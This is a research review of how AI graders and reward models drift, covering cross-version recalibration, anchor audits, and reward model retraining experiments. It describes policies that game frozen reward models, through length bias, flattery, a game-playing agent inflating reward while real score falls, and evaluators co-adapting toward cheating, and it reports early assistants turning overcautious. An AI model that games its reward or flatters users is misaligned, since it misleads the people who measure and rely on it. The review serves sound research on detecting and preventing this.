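Switching to a different model family can disrupt grading more than updating within the same family. When Zhang and Yang compared models across families, average scores differed by as much as 1.6 standard deviations, and the median rank correlation was 0.30. In the worst case, two models disagreed on 59 percent of decisions to accept or reject a proposal. But switching from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4 would have brought the scores closer to the human reviewers' scores, so a large disagreement with the old grader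 is not alone a reason to reject a new one.

New versions could also score differently because they know more or recognise published work. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions the same extracted facts about each proposal. This reduced the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Facts about the general field, unrelated to the specific proposal, had at least as much effect, so the effect evidently came more from adding text than from the information in it.

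Better evidence might still align two versions. The researchers deliberately chose facts that contained no evaluation, and these covered only about 5 percent of the flaws reviewers had confirmed. Short lists of defects looked more promising in an exploratory analysis, but the effect disappeared in a preregistered replication on Mistral. The researchers didn't test evidence written by experts.

The effect of each update also depended on the type of work. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with deliberate bugs, Qwen's severity hardly changed. The new Mistral model was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one, but it separated correct code from faulty code about as well, and no single score accounted for more than 31 percent of its grades. A programme that used Mistral for both proposals and code would need to check it separately on each.

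### Converting old scores to a new scale

After an update, a programme may want to compare thousands of old scores with new ones. It can have both versions of the grader score some anchor items, work out how the scores correspond, and convert the remaining old scores. Zhang and Yang's conversions predict the score the new version would have given each proposal, so they don't restore an earlier standard.

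In a preregistered test, Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchor items and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. Instead, the line made the gap slightly larger for Qwen and much larger for Gemma. The old Gemma model had given every anchor item between 6 and 8 points, which was too narrow a range to estimate how to convert its lower scores.

Drawing the anchors at random from the ordinary proposals worked better. With 40 anchors, the line typically removed about 76 percent of Qwen's average gap. With 80, it still failed the two-thirds test for Gemma in 77 percent of draws. Better anchors therefore solved much of Qwen's problem, which was mainly a change of severity, but not Gemma's.

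Zhang and Yang also compared several conversions fitted to 40 of the original anchors. The table shows the average error, in points, when each one predicted the new version's score for other proposals:

| Conversion | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Same number added to every score | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Ordinal probit, a model for ordered categories | 0.81 | 1.21 |
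| Any curve that never reverses the order (isotonic) | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Matching the two versions' score distributions | 0.87 | 1.33 |

No recalibration method improved on Gemma's original scores, and the more flexible methods did worst. For Qwen, the best method reduced the average error by less than 3 percent.

Even a straight line fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of differences between versions by less than 8 percent. Zhang and Yang take this as evidence that a single conversion can't capture what changed. This is fair for Gemma, whose differences were repeatable (a correlation of 0.81 between two passes). For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the differences were noise from single gradings. Leaving them in place doesn't show that the conversion missed a real change in how Qwen judged the proposals.

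Conversion looked more useful for selecting the best 30 percent of proposals. For this task, the researchers rescored some proposals with the new version and converted the old scores for the others. They measured success by F1, which for two selections of equal size is the share of proposals they have in common. For Qwen, isotonic conversion raised the overlap with the new version's own selection from 77.7 to 83.3 percent. The conversion can't reorder proposals that have only old scores, so the gain came from putting old and new scores on a common scale.

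This selection was also better when judged by the reviewers' soundness scores, with its shortfall from the best possible selection falling by 40 percent. A Bayesian method, which combined the converted scores with new scores as they came in, reached an overlap of 90 to 94 percent when the new version rescored 80 to 150 proposals. Some of that gain is automatic, because 150 proposals is about half the pool and the method doesn't have to predict scores the new version has already given. The Bayesian selection also had a larger shortfall in soundness than the isotonic one, 0.46 compared with 0.32.

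For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the preregistered measure was again the overlap between selections, but this time none of the ranked scores came from the new version. The conversion preserved the order of the proposals, so the overlap was 72.7 percent with or without it.

The benefit appeared when the researchers used a fixed pass mark of 6 points. The two versions then disagreed on whether to accept 33 percent of proposals before conversion and 19 percent afterwards. Zhang and Yang made this comparison only after the planned test had found nothing, so the result needs replication. It is plausible, though, because GPT-5.5 was clearly stricter, and a shift in strictness matters most near a pass mark.

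The simplest alternative is to have the new version regrade everything. That would be far too expensive with human examiners, but here it would take a few hundred gradings, not many more than the anchor items required. Conversion makes more sense for a large archive, or when only the scores of the old work remain.

### Checking a new version before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings that a programme can run before a new version scores anything that matters. Both versions score the same anchor items several times, and the programme then asks three questions in order:

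- Has the new version stopped distinguishing good work from bad? It fails if more than half of its scores are identical, or if sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart. The programme should then not use it.
- Has the ranking changed by more than sampling noise? This is so if the two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself. The programme should then regrade the old work or keep the old version.
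- Do the two versions disagree on more than 10 percent of pass or fail decisions? If so, the programme should adjust the scores.

The first question is the most useful, since asking it would have revealed the Mistral failure with little effort. Zhang and Yang recommend checking for both signs of this failure, a small gap between sound and flawed anchors and a concentration of scores on a single value. The gap fell below the threshold in only 51 percent of resampled anchor sets, so checking it alone would have missed the problem about half the time, while the concentration of scores was unmistakable.

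The question about ranking is harder to use as written. Zhang and Yang report how well each version agreed with itself for four of the five updates, and in all four the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself. For example, in the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rank correlation on anchor items was 0.85 between versions and 0.89 and 0.92 within them. A programme following the audit would therefore have regraded in all four cases and never reached the advice to adjust scores. When Zhang and Yang tested the audit on the GPT and DeepSeek updates, they applied only the thresholds from the other two questions. A usable ranking question would need a threshold for how large a difference matters and an allowance for sampling error in a set of 48 items.

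The researchers also chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but finalized them before testing the two commercial updates. Both times, the audit recommended adjusting the scores. This shows the procedure can run on new models, but DeepSeek never scored the full pool, so nobody knows whether adjusting its scores would have helped.

The anchor items also did not predict the size of a change very well. They overstated the shift in Gemma's severity, as the table of updates shows, and understated the shift in GPT's, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on ordinary proposals. The two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5 percent of pass or fail decisions for anchor items (6 out of 48), but on 33 percent for ordinary proposals. With a slightly different set of anchors, a programme could have seen less than 10 percent disagreement and concluded that no adjustment was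 necessary.

How a programme chooses its anchors matters at least as much as how many it has. Zhang and Yang repeated their audit on smaller samples and found that, for Qwen and Gemma, 16 to 24 items usually led to the same result as all 48, as long as each sample contained both sound and flawed work. When they drew eight items without regard to quality, 62 percent of samples couldn't support a comparison between sound and flawed work. Results close to a threshold were unreliable at every sample size they tried, and they recommend checking these results on a larger set of ordinary work.

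Together with the failed conversions, this suggests keeping two sets of items. A small set of clearly sound and clearly flawed items is good for detecting a grader that no longer works. To estimate an adjustment, a programme needs a random sample of its ordinary work, with enough weak and strong items to cover the whole scale.

### Putting scored examples in the prompt

A programme can also try to change the grader instead of its scores. For an AI grader, the equivalent of an examiner's sample responses is a scored example in the prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, compared this with two other methods. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The grader scored every answer separately from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the correct answer had the highest score, with no tie. The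 table shows how often GPT-5.4 did so:

| Prompt | One grading | Average of eight gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a one-sentence criterion for the type of question | 74.7% | 83.6% |
| With a good answer and its score | 72.4% | 81.3–81.7% |
| With a poor answer and its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a scored answer to a different type of question | 72.4% | 81.3–81.7% |

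Giving the grader a scored example raised the success rate by at most about two percentage points with one grading and hardly at all with eight. An example from a different type of question worked as well as a good answer to the same type, so the grader was probably not learning what a good answer to that type looks like. The one-sentence criterion did better and added almost nothing to the cost. It helped most on mathematics questions, where it raised the success rate with one grading by 12 percentage points. The standard prompt had asked the grader to consider qualities such as creativity, which matter little in mathematics.

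These results are weak evidence against using examples scored by experts, because GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself. Such examples may help a grader use its scale consistently, but they don't provide an outside standard.

The gain from averaging may also be smaller than it looks. With one grading, 20.4 percent of questions ended in a tie, which counted as a failure, and averaging eight gradings cut that to 4.5 percent. Choosing at random between tied answers could have raised the single-grading result by up to ten points, about the same as the gain from averaging. Averaging is still useful, but much of its advantage here probably came from finer scores. Three gradings gave most of the benefit, and smaller models gained the most.

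In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used human-rated examples to adjust AI graders of AI-written answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Scores from three open models had an average correlation of only 0.08 with human ratings, which rose to 0.13 after further training on human labels. One of the models, sarvam-m, reached 0.18 with both further training and human-rated examples in its prompt. Rescaling a trained model's scores to match human ratings never did as well.

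This is the better test of re-anchoring to a human standard, but it used only one model, and a correlation of 0.18 is still very low, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in human scores. The researchers also didn't test whether the same examples would bring an updated model back to an earlier standard.

With fewer than about 40 anchor items, the uncertainty around the rescaled grader's correlation included zero. A straight-line adjustment with a positive slope can't change the correlation on a single criterion, because it preserves the order and relative spacing of the scores. But when the true correlation is close to zero, a small sample can easily produce a negative slope, which would reverse the grader's ranking. This is a likely reason for the poor results with few anchors. It wouldn't apply to a grader that ranks work well but has become too harsh, so 40 isn't a general minimum,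 and ten or twenty representative items might be enough for such a grader.

Further training on human labels had an effect similar to rescaling. Before training, the three models' scores varied only about a third as much as human scores, and afterwards they varied slightly more than human scores. But Mukherjee and colleagues broke down the changes in the scores and found that no more than 3.5 percent of any change was a move towards the human pattern. In two of the models, between 17 and 30 percent of the change exaggerated differences they already made. Anyone who retrained such a grader and checked only the average and spread of its scores would greatly overestimate how well the retraining had worked.

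Combining several AI graders doesn't necessarily supply the missing standard either. In a second data set from the same study, five AI graders and three people rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The average of two AI graders matched the human raters about as closely as another person did when judging whether an answer met the task's requirements. But even all five together matched them less closely than another person did when judging whether the language was acceptable, with a correlation of about 0.38 compared with 0.43 for a person.

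On that language criterion, scores correlated at 0.36 among the AI graders and also among the people, but at only 0.21 between individual AI graders and people. If a programme took its reference scores from a panel of AI graders, a new version of the grader could pass every check by sharing the panel's standard. For criteria like this one, people need to score at least some of the anchor items.

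## Experiments on retraining reward models

Unlike the AI graders that Zhang and Yang tested on research proposals, a reward model influences the work it scores, because the policy learns to write whatever gets a high score. If the reward model overrates something, the policy produces more of it, so even a frozen reward model can lose accuracy within a single training run.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

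Labellers read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a model whose scores, r, predict those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

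The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so adding 3 to both changes nothing. Labellers never compare answers to different prompts, so the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, therefore warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0 in March, and its replacement scores the same answers 5.0 and 4.0 in April. Both models predict that labellers will prefer the first answer 73 percent of the time, so both fit the labels equally well. A developer who tracked the average score would see it rise by three points, although the answers are the same.

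Comparing score levels between reward models requires an anchor, since each model's scores can include an arbitrary constant. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's answers had an average score of zero. These anchor answers don't need reference scores from experts, because they only set a common zero. The prompts must be the same each time, because the constant can differ between prompts.

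The spread of the scores can change too, because it depends on how consistently labellers choose. If new labellers agree with each other more, the gaps between scores will grow even if the answers stay the same.

### Why a frozen reward model becomes less accurate

A score reflects the quality of an answer plus some error. Training favours high scores, so it also favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. In the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that

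real gain = apparent gain × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

If the variance of the scoring errors is one third that of quality, three quarters of any rise in score reflects a real improvement in quality. Selecting for high scores makes them overstate quality, but quality still rises whenever the score does.

Quality can fall once the policy writes answers unlike any the labellers saw. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on pairs in which the longer answer was always better. The model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

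Even unlimited labels on the original answers generally wouldn't produce the best reward model for the policy's later answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that no reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers that labellers compared. The best approximation for the later answers is generally different.

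Over-optimisation occurs when a reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers stagnates or falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early case from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new player from scratch. The player's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

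### One cycle of retraining

To refresh a reward model, a developer has the latest policy write pairs of answers and asks labellers to choose between them. The developer sets some of the new pairs aside, adds the rest to the old ones and trains a new reward model. If the new model predicts the labellers' choices on the held-out pairs better than the old one, the developer uses the anchor answers to set the zero point of its scores. The developer then either continues training the policy from where it stopped or restarts it from its original starting point.

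Most developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference model, usually its starting point. They measure the distance as KL divergence. For each answer the policy writes, they divide the policy's probability of writing it by the reference model's and take the logarithm, then average over answers. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those that labellers have seen.

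### Over-optimisation measured

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out 10,000 of these and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

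The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

gain = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and by 2.7 times that distance the formula puts the policy back where it started. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. A larger policy started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising distance had the same effect as stopping the training early.

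More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, while training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of labels, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many to buy for each refresh.

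They did predict the effect of retraining. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the gain becomes

gain = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each further round should help, but by less. Gao and colleagues had not tested this prediction, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

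### Weekly refreshes with human labels

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced both the reward model and the policy with newly trained ones roughly once a week. Paid crowdworkers talked to each new policy and chose between pairs of its answers, and the researchers added these choices to the existing data. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers collected labels on several versions of the policy at once.

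The refreshed policies did better than one trained only on the original data, but they also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 of the original pairs and another on a mixture of about 15,000 original pairs, 15,000 in which an early reward model had picked the best of several answers, and 15,000 from refreshed policies. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is still the best evidence that fresh human labels are more useful than the same number of old ones, although it compares only one training run of each kind.

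Fresh labels didn't fix a flaw in the instructions Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers. To find weaknesses, they asked the workers to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. Some early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would have had the same gap. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they planned to ask workers for the best answer instead of the worst.

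Meta refreshed its reward models on a larger scale, collecting 14 weekly batches with more than a million comparisons in total, according to *Llama 2* (2023). As the policy improved, labellers rated far more pairs as nearly equal. This makes individual labels less informative, particularly because labellers are not perfectly consistent. If they choose the better answer 60 percent of the time instead of 80, establishing which answer is better with the same confidence takes about 13 times as many labels.

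*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made the prompts harder as the policy improved, discarded pairs that labellers found too similar, and trained each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far. Neither Llama report compares retrained reward models with ones that were not retrained, so they show that Meta considered retraining worthwhile, but not how much it helped.

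### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, followed by 6,000 steps of policy training. They ran nearly every version of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

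In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences if each round restarted the policy from its original state. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with every round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

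Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels:

| Labels used to train each reward model | Prompts' worth of labels in round 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round 1 |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better still |
| All labels so far | 4,000 | Best |

The first row is the clearest evidence that fresh labels matter, because the reward model had no more labels in round 4 than in round 1. The advantage of keeping all the labels is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned very little from fewer than 2,000 pairs. If something similar held here, a second thousand labels would have helped a lot even if they had come from the original policy.

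Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the successive reward models by averaging either their scores or their parameters. At 70 million parameters, this did no better than using the latest model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one gave results close to those from pooling all the labels. Both methods require running every past reward model during policy training, so they save time training on the labels but slow policy training.

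Results also depended on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the previous policy, the gold score had collapsed by the second round, and its average did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model couldn't repair a policy that had already over-optimised, partly because the policy's answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Restarting from the original policy avoided this but discarded anything it had learned in earlier rounds. Restarting from a blend of the original and latest policies produced steady improvement, but scores did not catch up with those from restarting at the original policy, and the worst runs failed.

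The gold model's choices were perfectly consistent, so harder comparisons for labellers can't explain why the gains levelled off. The shrinking benefit agrees with Gao and colleagues' prediction but doesn't confirm their formula. The policy had 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

### Retraining without new labels

Human labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried reusing old ones. Their method trains a new reward model on the same pairs of answers but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If both answers in a pair are now twice as likely as they were under the original policy, the pair should count four times as much (2 × 2).

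For whole answers, these ratios become so extreme that a few pairs would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues greatly reduced the differences between them. With their settings, a pair that has become a million times less likely loses only about 1.4 percent of its influence.

They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers that the policy wrote. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries in 73.6 percent of cases with three reward models in succession, compared with 62.9 percent for a single one. These figures are averages over three seeds for a policy with 1 billion parameters. On chatbot tasks, the improvement was only about three percentage points. In a longer run with a single seed, the summarising results were:

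| Successive reward models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 59.7% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 74.4% | 74.9% |

The gains nearly stopped at the fifth stage, and the new reward models account for only part of the earlier gains. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. When they made only that change and kept the old reward model, the win rate was 67.5 percent, so about two thirds of the 12-point gain over three stages came without retraining the reward model. The remaining four points come from single runs, and results varied by two or three points between seeds, so the benefit of reweighting old labels is plausible but not well established.

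Retraining the reward model didn't require buying labels, but doing it more often than every 100,000 answers made the final policy worse. This was probably because Ackermann and colleagues reset the part of the training algorithm that forecasts scores with each new reward model, and its forecasts were poor for a while afterwards. Two retrainings lengthened the whole run by a moderate 19 percent.

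### Updating the reward model continuously

Other researchers update the reward model throughout training. *Cooper* (2025) trained a policy to solve mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on test problems dropped from 58 percent to below 52 percent at around step 120, while its training rewards jumped to nearly the maximum. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, rewards stayed around half the maximum and accuracy finished at 58.05 percent, barely higher than it had been with the fixed model before the drop. Updating prevented the loss, but stopping training just before the drop would have worked about as well. Knowing when to stop, however, requires a test independent of the reward model, like the one these researchers had.

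*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a stronger "expert" model to grade fresh answers from the latest policy at fixed intervals, then trained the reward model further on those grades. The interval made little difference within a reasonable range. In a version that put the feedback in the prompt instead of training on it, the researchers waited for signs of over-optimisation before updating.

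The fastest retraining schedule is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where a simulator of human choices compared two of 16 sampled answers for each prompt. Earlier online methods improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. The researchers avoided this by adding an "affirmative nudge" to the policy's update rule. Frequent updating was evidently not enough without a stable way to train the policy.

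| Study | What changed | How often | Did the gains last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Labels and reward model | About weekly | Beat equal-sized old data; no long-run test |
| Wolf and colleagues | Labels and reward model | Every 6,000 policy steps | Levelled off after three rounds |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model only | Every 100,000 answers | Levelled off at the fifth stage |
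| *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* | Labels and reward model | Every few hundred steps | Similar across reasonable intervals |
| *Cooper* | Reward model | Alongside the policy | Accuracy held where a fixed model collapsed |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Labels and reward model | Every 64 prompts | Yes, with an adjusted update rule |

These schedules are hard to compare because a "step" involves different amounts of training in each study. How far the policy moves between updates should matter more than the number of steps. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) illustrates this with a different task, training a model to predict its own behaviour. Refreshing the labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps brought no improvement and lengthened training by 25 to 60 percent. After about 250 steps, the model's answers had changed too little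 for new labels to differ much from the old ones.

A frozen reward model can also remain accurate for a while, but it may still be unsafe to maximise. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a fixed scoring model to train policies on problems with checkable answers. The researchers measured how often the model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, and found no significant decline over 310 steps in the training runs they classed as healthy. Even the steepest downward trend would have lowered this rate by less than two percentage points. However, in every run that used continuous scores, performance eventually declined and answer length drifted because the policy exploited a residual length bias.

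Some researchers penalise specific exploits instead of retraining the reward model. These penalties can only cover exploits that a person or program has noticed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot for conversations with simulated patients, adding penalties as exploits emerged, such as asking several questions at once. Scores on a separate benchmark stayed high, but the reward model was still easy to game, and the chatbot found many of the same exploits in long conversations as in single replies.

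### Labels from people and labels from the model

Most of these experiments got their new labels from a gold model, an expert model or a simulator instead of people. These sources still provide a standard from outside the policy and its reward model. Only Bai and colleagues compared new human labels with an equal number of older ones.

When the new labels come from the system being trained, nothing outside it corrects its errors. Ackermann and colleagues tested one such method, RLP-SPG. The policy wrote ten answers to a prompt, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. Each new training pair used an answer from the largest group as "preferred" and one from a smaller group as "rejected". The label therefore reflects how often the policy gives an answer, which may have little to do with its quality.

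| Task and policy | One reward model, no retraining | Retrained on synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

Retraining on synthetic labels did worse than not retraining in three of the four cases. This isn't conclusive, because Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the method. On the summaries they also trained the policy for less time, and the Pythia results varied widely between seeds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes from other work that rewards that a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that update together can settle on a new form of cheating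 that meets both their objectives. The human graders and the machine that recalibrated to each other had the same problem.

*EvoHIL* (2026), a robotics project, shows how to update a reward model often without using the model's own judgments as labels. Its reward model is a classifier that judges from camera images whether a robot has completed its task. The classifier keeps learning during use, but an example is labeled a success only if a person confirms it. If the classifier rewards the robot for an unconfirmed success, the example enters the training data as a failure. A new version must also pass a test on held-out examples before it replaces the old one, and training discourages large departures from a frozen original. The drawback is that real successes are labeled failures whenever the person forgets to confirm them.

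*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a reward model that writes critiques. A second model scores those critiques, and at each iteration the researchers update the second model on a reserved set of examples before it scores the rest.

### Does held-out accuracy predict a better policy?

The usual test of a new reward model is the share of held-out pairs on which it prefers the same answer as the labellers. This share can fall even if the reward model is no worse. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues was right on 74 percent of pairs from their early models, 70 percent from the middle stage and 67 percent from refreshed policies. The later answers were better and closer in quality. Under the preference formula, even a perfect reward model's score on this test would fall from 74 to 67 percent if the typical gap between two answers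 shrank from 1.05 points to 0.71. Developers should therefore compare the old and new reward models on the same pairs.

Those pairs also need to come from the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that public benchmarks contain answers from other models, so a reward model's accuracy on them may not reflect its accuracy on the answers it will score in training.

Even on suitable pairs, a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the policy it will produce. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies against many reward models in a synthetic setting. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but the correlation was weak, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. Validation loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones,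 may be a better guide. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss held up equally well when policies were optimised against them, whatever the reward models' size or amount of training data.

A reward model can have high accuracy on held-out pairs and still have a flaw that matters when it is used to select or train on answers. Suppose a reward model works very well, except that it greatly overrates a phrase found in one answer in a thousand. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and 500 held-out pairs would contain about one example. But if a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 percent chance that it contains the phrase. Reinforcement learning would reward the phrase each time it appeared until the policy used it constantly.

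Average scores can hide differences between reward-model scores and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions moved closer together at first and then apart as the policy moved further from its starting point, even in later rounds where the averages stayed close.

Bai and colleagues describe a more demanding check, in which people compare versions of the policy from different points in training. They found that the policy improved considerably, but crowdworkers' preferences between versions didn't match the reward model's predictions. This check needs new human labels and comes after the developer has paid for the training, but it measures the result that matters, which is whether people prefer the later versions.

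"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes an experiment that split preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model was used to train the policy and the other to score it. Their scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Such a gap is a sign that training has gone too far. The lack of a gap is weaker evidence that training is sound, because both reward models learned from the same group of labellers. If those labellers liked flattery, for example, both models would reward it, and the policy could become as flattering as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 without any gap appearing.

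## Rescoring fixed work to detect a changed grader

In the experiments on AI graders and reward models, researchers knew when a grader had changed because they had changed it themselves. Most programmes have only the scores. If the average falls from 3.4 to 3.1, either the work got worse or the grader got stricter, and the scores alone can't show which. A company that misjudges the cause may withdraw a good version of its chatbot or leave a faulty one running.

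Examination boards and AI developers both check whether a grader has changed by having the current grader rescore old work. The work is the same, so if its scores fall by more than chance would explain, the grader has changed.

### Old responses in a new season's scoring

Examination boards call this trend scoring. They keep a sample of an earlier year's responses, mix them into the current year's scoring without showing graders the old scores, and compare the two sets of scores. The result matters most for questions that appear in both years, because these link the two tests.

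Equating puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale. Questions repeated from last year show whether this year's candidates are stronger or weaker, which lets the exam board work out how hard the new questions are. Suppose a repeated essay question averaged 3.0 points last year and 2.8 this year, and today's graders give last year's essays 0.15 points less than they originally got. Stricter grading then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.2-point fall, and the candidates for only 0.05. A board that ignored the change in grading would conclude that this year's candidates were weaker than they are. The new questions would then look easier than they are, and equating would lower everyone's results, including for multiple-choice answers, which graders don't score.

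A board can subtract the measured difference, an adjustment the Center for Assessment describes. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, mention two more drastic options. The board can treat the essay as a different question in each year, so that it no longer links the tests, or drop it from the current year. Both options leave fewer questions for comparing the tests.

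### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Boards rarely rescore a purely random sample. A proportional sample has the same mix of scores as the original year, while a balanced one has equal numbers of each score. NAEP mixes the two, partly to have enough examples of rare scores to diagnose problems and retrain graders. This approach is sensible, but it makes the simple before-and-after comparison wrong.

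For example, suppose responses get a 1 or a 2, and 80 percent deserve a 2. Graders are right 90 percent of the time in both years, so the grading has not changed.

| Score last year | Share of all responses | Share that get a 2 on rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 35% |
| 2 | 74% | 88% |

In a proportional sample, 74 percent get a 2 both times. In a balanced sample, 50 percent had a 2 last year and 61 percent get one now, so the graders appear to have become more lenient by 0.11 points. This happens because many of the responses with a 1 were good responses that a grader had mistakenly scored too low, and a second scoring usually corrects that. With 100 responses, a paired t-test (the standard test for a change between two scores of the same items) would give about 2.4, above the usual cut-off of about 2. Rescoring more responses would make this false alarm more likely.

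Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by using the double scoring from the original year. They take the responses that a first grader gave a particular score, and compare the second scores from that year with today's scores. In the example, last year's second grader would also have scored 35 percent of the 1s as 2s, so the same rate today is no sign of drift.

Now suppose the graders really have become stricter. The board has 100 responses at each old score for each year's comparison:

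| First grader's score last year | 2s from second grader last year | 2s from today's graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% |

The simple comparison still points the wrong way, since today's graders give a 2 to 52.5 percent of a sample that originally had 50 percent. The table shows that they are stricter at both levels. To combine the levels, one of the statistics that Donoghue and Sgammato tested is

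E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here wₖ is the share of all original responses with score k, x̄ₖ and ȳₖ are the average second scores then and now, and sₖ is the standard error of their difference. Each row alone gives about 1.55, which is not significant. Together they give 0.085 / 0.042, or about 2.05, which is just significant.

The researchers simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. They varied the number of rescored responses from 50 to 1,000, the number of score points from two to five, the sampling design, the difficulty of the question, how severe the graders were, and how sharply they distinguished good work from bad. They kept the quality of each response fixed between the two scorings.

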